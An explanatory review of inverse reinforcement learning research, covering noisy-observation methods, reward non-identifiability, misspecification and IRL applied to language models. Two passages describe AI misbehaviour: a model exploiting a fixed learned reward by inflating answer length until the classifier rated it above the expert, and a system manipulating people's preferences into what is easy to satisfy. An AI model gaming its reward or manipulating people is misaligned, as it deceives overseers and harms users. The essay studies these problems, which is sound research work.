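Noisy perception can lead a learner to infer the wrong preferences from an expert's behavior. Suppose a worker bins a blemished onion but the camera misses the blemish. The learner sees the worker throw away a good onion and may infer that the worker wants to discard good onions. Shahryari and Doshi, in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning Under Noisy Observations* (2017), added a model of the sensor's errors to IRL, but the learner had to have this model in advance. In *Online Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Learned Observation Model* (2023), Arora, Doshi and Banerjee introduced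 RIMEO, which estimates the model from the data.

RIMEO breaks each observation into yes-or-no features, such as whether the onion is blemished and whether it is moving to the bin. Feature j has an unknown probability pⱼ of being perceived correctly. If errors in different features are independent, the chance of a particular observation, given what really happened, is

the product of pⱼ over the correct features × the product of (1 − pⱼ) over the wrong ones

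If the camera gets blemishes right 70% of the time and locations right 90% of the time, it will get the blemish wrong and the location right in 0.3 × 0.9 = 27% of cases.

The learner estimates pⱼ from the confidence scores that its vision software attaches to each observation, because it has no ground truth against which to count mistakes. It chooses the highest-entropy probabilities that agree with those scores. It then samples trajectories that could have produced the observations and learns feature weights from those trajectories.

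This makes RIMEO dependent on the confidence scores. If the software gives high confidence scores to wrong outputs, the learner will treat those outputs as reliable. RIMEO's convergence proof does not rule this out, because it assumes that the estimated error model approaches the true one as data accumulate. The proof also multiplies any error in that model by the trajectory length and the number of observation features, which is a factor of 24 for three-step trajectories and the eight features used for onions.

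In the onion test, Arora and colleagues trained the methods on videos of a human sorter. RIMEO's learned behaviour accuracy (LBA) reached 96%. A simpler version, which treated every observation as correct when estimating the error model, levelled off at around 70%. Adversarial IRL (AIRL), which learns with neural networks, peaked at 48%. The simpler version is the more informative comparison because it shares RIMEO's later steps, while AIRL lacked the 11 reward features that the researchers designed for RIMEO. Arora suggests rerunning AIRL with those features.

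The sorting itself took place in a simulator, again with 24 onions. RIMEO binned eight blemished onions and one good one, for a precision of 89%. The simpler version binned eight blemished onions and three good ones, for 73%. RIMEO also learned more accurately than competing methods in a simulated patrol.

The researchers acknowledge that observation features must be binary and independent, and that all of them must appear in the first session. Independence is hard to achieve with a camera, because bad lighting could hide a blemish and blur the position of the hand at once.

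### Learning without hand-built features

RIMEO still requires someone to design the reward features. The dissertation's last method, robust-AIRL, avoids this by adapting AIRL, in which two neural networks are trained against each other. One produces behaviour, and the other learns a reward function as it is trained to distinguish that behaviour from the expert's. When the demonstration is noisy, the second network learns the noise as part of the expert's behaviour.

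Robust-AIRL cleans the data first. For each time step, it samples a likely true state and action based on the noisy observation, the steps before and after, and the policy learned so far. It repeats this until the second network's output settles, then trains on the samples. The sampling requires a model of the sensor's errors, which RIMEO was designed not to need.

In a simulated patrol where actions were occasionally misread, the robot evaded the patroller in 59–66% of runs with robust-AIRL and 45–53% with ordinary AIRL. Arora also tested robust-AIRL on three standard simulations of running and hopping robots. The table gives the average total reward per run, measured by the true reward function, with the correlation between learned and true rewards in brackets. SSRR is a competing method designed to outperform a flawed demonstration.

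| | Hopper | Walker2D | Half Cheetah |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expert | 2810 | 2700 | 2507 |
| AIRL, clean data | 2130 (0.95) | 2204 (0.94) | 2251 (0.96) |
| AIRL, noisy data | 702 (0.87) | 848 (0.85) | 750 (0.86) |
| Robust-AIRL, noisy data | 1810 (0.96) | 1390 (0.93) | 1662 (0.94) |
| SSRR, noisy data | 2050 (0.81) | 1932 (0.90) | 1555 (0.87) |

Robust-AIRL recovers much of what was lost to the noise, but the conditions were favourable because Arora added the noise artificially and gave the learner an error model that matched it.

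The table also shows why comparing rewards number by number can mislead. On noisy data, AIRL's rewards had a correlation of at least 0.85 with the true ones, but its policies earned less than a third of the expert's total. In two of the three simulations, SSRR learned a less accurate reward than robust-AIRL but earned more. This may be partly because some policy networks trained better than others.

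Arora had no true reward for a data set of a real person sorting onions, and so had to use the learned reward to compare the person's behaviour with the robot's. The error was 0.20 for AIRL with clean data, 0.30 for AIRL with added noise and 0.24 for robust-AIRL. This is weak evidence, because each method was evaluated with the reward it had learned. For example, a reward that gave every action the same positive number would give an error of zero on trajectories of equal length.

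Arora's publication list in the dissertation includes no separate paper on robust-AIRL. The dissertation proposes combining robust-AIRL with RIMEO, so that one system could learn both the sensor's errors and the reward without hand-built reward features. It also suggests extending MME-MTIRL to continuous movements and I2RL methods to cases where the effects of the expert's actions are not known in advance. None of the four methods was built to handle hidden steps, mixed preferences and sensor errors together, though all three could easily occur when a camera is watching a busy onion line.

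## What the evidence says about learning human values

Arora and Doshi claim only that another agent can reuse a learned reward unchanged if the agent shares the expert's environment, actions and goals, and that the reward is still a useful starting point if the two agents differ mildly. A robot taking over an onion sorter's job roughly meets these conditions. Learning human values requires much more. A system would have to cope with new situations and account for people's mistakes, because people often act against what they want.

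*PAC Apprenticeship Learning with Bayesian Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, by Bajgar, Gould and colleagues, is about aligning AI systems with human preferences. It cites Arora and Doshi's survey only as a review of the IRL literature, and takes its case for IRL from Stuart Russell.

### The hopeful case

Russell proposed three principles for beneficial AI: the system's only objective is to realise human preferences, it is initially uncertain what those preferences are, and its ultimate source of information about them is human behaviour. Bajgar and colleagues suggest that Bayesian IRL could put these principles into practice, with the prior representing the system's initial uncertainty. If two rewards are equally likely given the demonstrations, the system can take both into account or ask for help.

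Cooperative IRL, which Hadfield-Menell, Dragan, Abbeel and Russell introduced in 2016, also gives the person a reason to help, since the robot works towards the person's reward. An onion sorter might begin with a few borderline onions to show the robot where the limit is, even though this slows the sorting.

In active IRL, the learner chooses which demonstrations to request. One earlier method selects demonstrations where the expert's actions are hardest to predict. Bajgar and colleagues tested it in a grid world with a "jail" that the agent cannot leave and where all actions are equally good. The expert acts at random there, so its actions stay unpredictable, and the method kept selecting the jail and learned nothing useful. Their own method selects the demonstration that should reveal most about the learner's serious mistakes. It found an optimal policy within ten demonstrations in all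 16 versions of this world.

They also proved a limit on how many questions the learner needs, on average, before its policy is probably close to the best one. If each question is about a single state, the limit is

4hA²(A − 1)³S / (δ(1 − exp(−β(1 − γ)ε))²)

where S and A are the numbers of states and actions, ε is the acceptable loss, δ is the acceptable chance of exceeding it, and β is how reliably the expert chooses. The learner's initial uncertainty, h, is at most ln 3 × SA(A − 1). For a grid of 100 squares with four moves, with ε and δ at 0.1, β at 4 and γ at 0.9, the limit is about 1.5 trillion questions. In an experiment on a grid of that size, a variant of the method met the same standard for ε and δ within 50. The theorem shows that learning will finish, but the experiment is a much better guide to how soon.

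Doshi's group has tested whether learned rewards transfer. In *Inversely Learning Transferable Rewards via Abstracted States*, Gui and Doshi (2025) learned a reward from behaviour in two or more versions of a task, then used it to train an agent in a version the learner had not seen. This worked in several simulated domains, including some from AssistiveGym, which simulates robots that help people with everyday care. A follow-up by Gui, Banerjee and Doshi, *ConTraIRL* (2026), learns separate representations of the goal and of how the environment responds, so a reward can carry over to new combinations of the two. These results support the survey's claim that rewards transfer, at least between related tasks.

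However, all this work relies on a model of how the expert's behaviour relates to the reward. Bajgar and colleagues, for instance, assume that β is known in advance, so their learner has to infer what the expert wants but not how the expert makes mistakes.

### One behaviour, three explanations

Watching an optimal agent in enough different environments can remove much of the usual reward ambiguity. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, describe a kind that more watching may not remove. They split a person into a reward R and a planner p, which turns the reward into a policy:

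π = p(R)

The planner p contains all the person's skill, biases and irrationality. The learner is given only the policy π and must infer both p and the reward function R.

Suppose an onion sorter bins every blemished onion. Here are three explanations:

| Sorter | Reward for binning a blemished onion | Reward for keeping it | How the sorter chooses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rational, with reward R | 1 | 0 | Takes the action with the highest reward |
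| Anti-rational, with reward −R | −1 | 0 | Takes the action with the lowest reward |
| Wants nothing | 0 | 0 | Follows a fixed rule: bin blemished onions |

All three sorters bin the onion. The same construction works for any policy in any number of states, so even a perfect record of someone's behaviour fits all three explanations. The choice of explanation matters for a robot designed to help, because a robot that acted on the second would start keeping the blemished onions.

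Armstrong and Mindermann proved that any reward is compatible with any behaviour, given a suitable planner. They also apply an earlier theorem to show that, whatever policy a system follows, there is some reward function under which its loss is at least half the largest possible.

The obvious response is that the second and third explanations are silly and that the learner should prefer simpler ones. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces the explanation, and they argue that this does not help:

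1. Every explanation contains the behaviour, since applying the planner to the reward produces it. No explanation can therefore be much shorter than the shortest description of the behaviour.
2. The silly explanations add very little to that description. One says "follow this policy", and another says "the reward is 1 for following this policy and 0 otherwise; maximise it".
3. Putting a minus sign in front of both the planner and the reward takes only a few more characters, so a sensible explanation and its exact opposite are about equally simple.

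The sensible explanation is probably longer than the silly ones, because it has to describe people's biases. In one experiment, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods, and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. A full explanation would have to include how large the effect is for each product, and why.

Armstrong and Mindermann offer this last point as a conjecture. Their results also depend on using a reasonable programming language, since someone could design one in which the right answer is very short. But the third step does not depend on the conjecture, and it shows that a learner cannot tell from simplicity alone whether people want something or its opposite.

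### How much does a learner have to assume?

Armstrong and Mindermann do not think the problem is hopeless. People constantly judge what others want and when others are being irrational. Their judgments often agree, so they must share some assumptions beyond a preference for simple explanations. Armstrong and Mindermann hope that a few modest assumptions of this kind will let a learner infer the rest from data.

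IRL methods already make such assumptions, usually that the expert chooses well apart from random slips. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, worked out how wrong these assumptions can be before the inferred reward fails. Assuming strictly optimal behaviour tolerates no error. The exponential rule from Bayesian IRL, in which better actions are more likely, tolerates much more. If the learner only needs to find the best policy for the environment where it watched the person, the rule works for almost any pattern of mistakes, provided the person takes the best action more often than any other in each state. If the learner needs to rank all policies correctly, the rule tolerates only a wrong value of β.

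One modest assumption is enough to learn what is best in a familiar environment, but people do not always satisfy it. Someone who wants to stop smoking may still light a cigarette most evenings. A learner using the exponential rule would infer that this person prefers to smoke, and observing more evenings would only strengthen that inference.

New environments are harder still. Skalse and Abate proved that even a tiny error in the discount factor γ can lead to a very wrong reward. The reason is that adding

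γΦ(next state) − Φ(present state)

to a reward does not change which policies are best, whatever function Φ is, so behaviour cannot show whether the learned reward contains such a term. But the term is only harmless for one value of γ. Suppose the learner's reward contains it with γ at 0.90, and a system then plans with γ at 0.91. The two versions of the term differ by 0.01 × Φ(next state). If Φ is 1,000 for some state, the system will act as if entering that state carried a penalty of 10, which could easily outweigh everything the person cares about.

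Their theorem measures the distance between two rewards on a scale from 0 to 1. If the learner's discount factor or transition probabilities are even slightly wrong, the error cannot be guaranteed to stay below 0.5. For people, the discount factor will nearly always be wrong, because IRL usually assumes that they discount the future at a constant rate, and a large body of behavioural research suggests that they do not.

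These worst cases show that some rewards that fit the behaviour are badly wrong, but not that a learner will pick one of them. A sensible prior would make a Φ of 1,000 unlikely if other rewards were around 1. Another of their theorems shows that small errors in the observed policy can cause large errors in the reward, but its proof uses rewards that are almost zero everywhere, which Skalse and Abate acknowledge are unlikely in practice. Hong and colleagues' 2022 analysis of the problem assumed that a single reward fits the data best. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, object that this is false in most real cases, which seems right given how common reward ambiguity is.

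According to Skalse and Abate, Chan and colleagues (2021) found in experiments that a wrong model of human behaviour can cause large errors in the inferred reward, but that a better model reduces them. Shah and colleagues (2019) tried to learn people's biases from data instead of specifying them, and ran into significant practical difficulties.

Modest assumptions therefore seem to be enough in familiar situations where people usually choose well, but they don't guarantee anything about new situations. Gui and Doshi's successful transfers don't contradict this, because their learner learned from more than one version of each task, while the theorem about transfer applies to a reward learned in a single environment.

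### From ranked demonstrations to language models

One way to learn more about what people want is to ask them to compare things. Arora and Doshi describe T-REX, a method by Brown and colleagues that learns a reward from demonstrations ranked from worse to better. For each pair, it trains a neural network to reduce

loss = −log [exp(R(better)) / (exp(R(better)) + exp(R(worse)))]

where R is the total reward of a trajectory. If the better trajectory is ahead by 1, the model gives a 73% chance that it ranks higher, and the loss is 0.31. If it is ahead by 3, the chance is 95% and the loss is 0.05.

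Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a standard way to train chatbots, commonly uses the same loss. People compare two answers to the same prompt, a reward model learns to score the preferred answer higher, and the chatbot learns to produce answers that score well. In this sense, the technique in the survey most closely related to how companies align language models is one it mentions only briefly.

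Rankings contain information that demonstrations lack. A learner that knows which of two poor attempts is better can work out the direction of improvement, and in simulated tasks T-REX did better than the demonstrators it learned from. A smoker might still rank an evening without cigarettes above one with them. But a ranking is also behaviour, and T-REX's loss function assumes that people's ranking errors follow an exponential rule. Armstrong and Mindermann cite evidence that the order of questions changes how people judge their own values.

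In *Inverse RL Helps Align AI by Imitating Humans*, Wiliński, Liu and Nagpal (2026) introduced PARED, a method that also applies IRL to language models without rankings. PARED describes each answer by eight features, including its length and another model's ratings of how helpful and harmless it is. A simple classifier learns to tell expert answers from the model's own, and answers that look more like an expert's get a higher reward. As the model improves, PARED keeps retraining the classifier on the model's latest answers.

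The main experiment used 4,000 expert answers, half written for adults and half for children. Despite the paper's title, the expert was GPT-5.1, not a person. The researchers trained two small models, Qwen2.5-3B and Gemma 3-4B, and used a third model to compare their answers with those of the original versions. The table gives the percentage of comparisons the trained model won, excluding ties.

| Training | Qwen | Gemma |
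|---|---|---|
| Copying the expert answers (fine-tuning) | 79.0 | 50.1 |
| Fine-tuning, then maximising average helpfulness and harmlessness | 73.8 | 75.9 |
| Fine-tuning, then PARED | 85.8 | 61.8 |

PARED did better than copying in both cases, so the inferred reward helped. But for Gemma, maximising the two ratings directly worked much better than inferring a reward from the demonstrations.

A further test shows what can happen when training optimizes a learned reward too hard. The researchers trained the classifier only once. It had learned to rate longer answers as more expert, so Qwen's average answer grew from 574 to 1,480 tokens (words or pieces of words), and its win rate fell to 58.1%. By the end, the classifier usually rated the model's answers as more expert than the expert's own. Retraining the classifier kept answers at about 650 tokens. Leaving length out of the features also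 worked, with a win rate of 83.7% even without retraining.

This is another form of the transfer problem. The fixed reward reflected how the expert's answers differed from the model's early ones, but it was a poor guide to the very long answers the model produced later. Retraining solves this only while there are expert answers to compare with, and there would be none for decisions that nobody has demonstrated.

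### Preferences that change and preferences that differ

Most IRL methods assume that the expert has one reward that never changes. Arora and Doshi list changing preferences as an open problem and say that the existing approach of treating them as several separate rewards is crude. Four years later, in the dissertation *Aligning Human and AI Systems*, Zeng (2025) uses IRL to train language models from demonstrations and still counts adapting to changing preferences among the field's critical challenges.

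In *Efficient Human-Robot Collaboration through Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, another dissertation from Doshi's group, Suresh (2024) models a human partner as having a type that can change during a task. The method learns a reward for each type, so the robot can adapt when the person changes. It is better suited to a worker who switches between known ways of working than to someone who comes to want something new, because the learner would have no reward for the new preference.

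A system that acts on people's preferences may also change them. If it persuades someone to want what is easy to provide, it can satisfy them perfectly. Armstrong and Mindermann suggest that one sign of manipulation is that the system pushes people into situations where they act badly by their own reward. To detect this, the learner would have to separate the reward from the planner, which it cannot do from behaviour alone.

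When people's preferences differ, learning algorithms can infer several reward functions. Arora's MME-MTIRL does this for onion-sorting techniques without labels showing which demonstrations belong together. PARED learns one reward function for adults and another for children, and a single model given the user's group as input reached win rates of 80.1% for adults and 91.5% for children. Both systems can serve one preference at a time.

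Many decisions do not allow this. Giving drivers more time at a traffic light gives pedestrians less, so someone has to decide how much each group's reward counts. Behaviour cannot settle that, because multiplying all of a person's rewards by ten leaves their best policy unchanged. Under the exponential rule, the larger rewards would make their choices more consistent, but so would a higher β, so the learner could not tell whether the person cared more or just made fewer mistakes.
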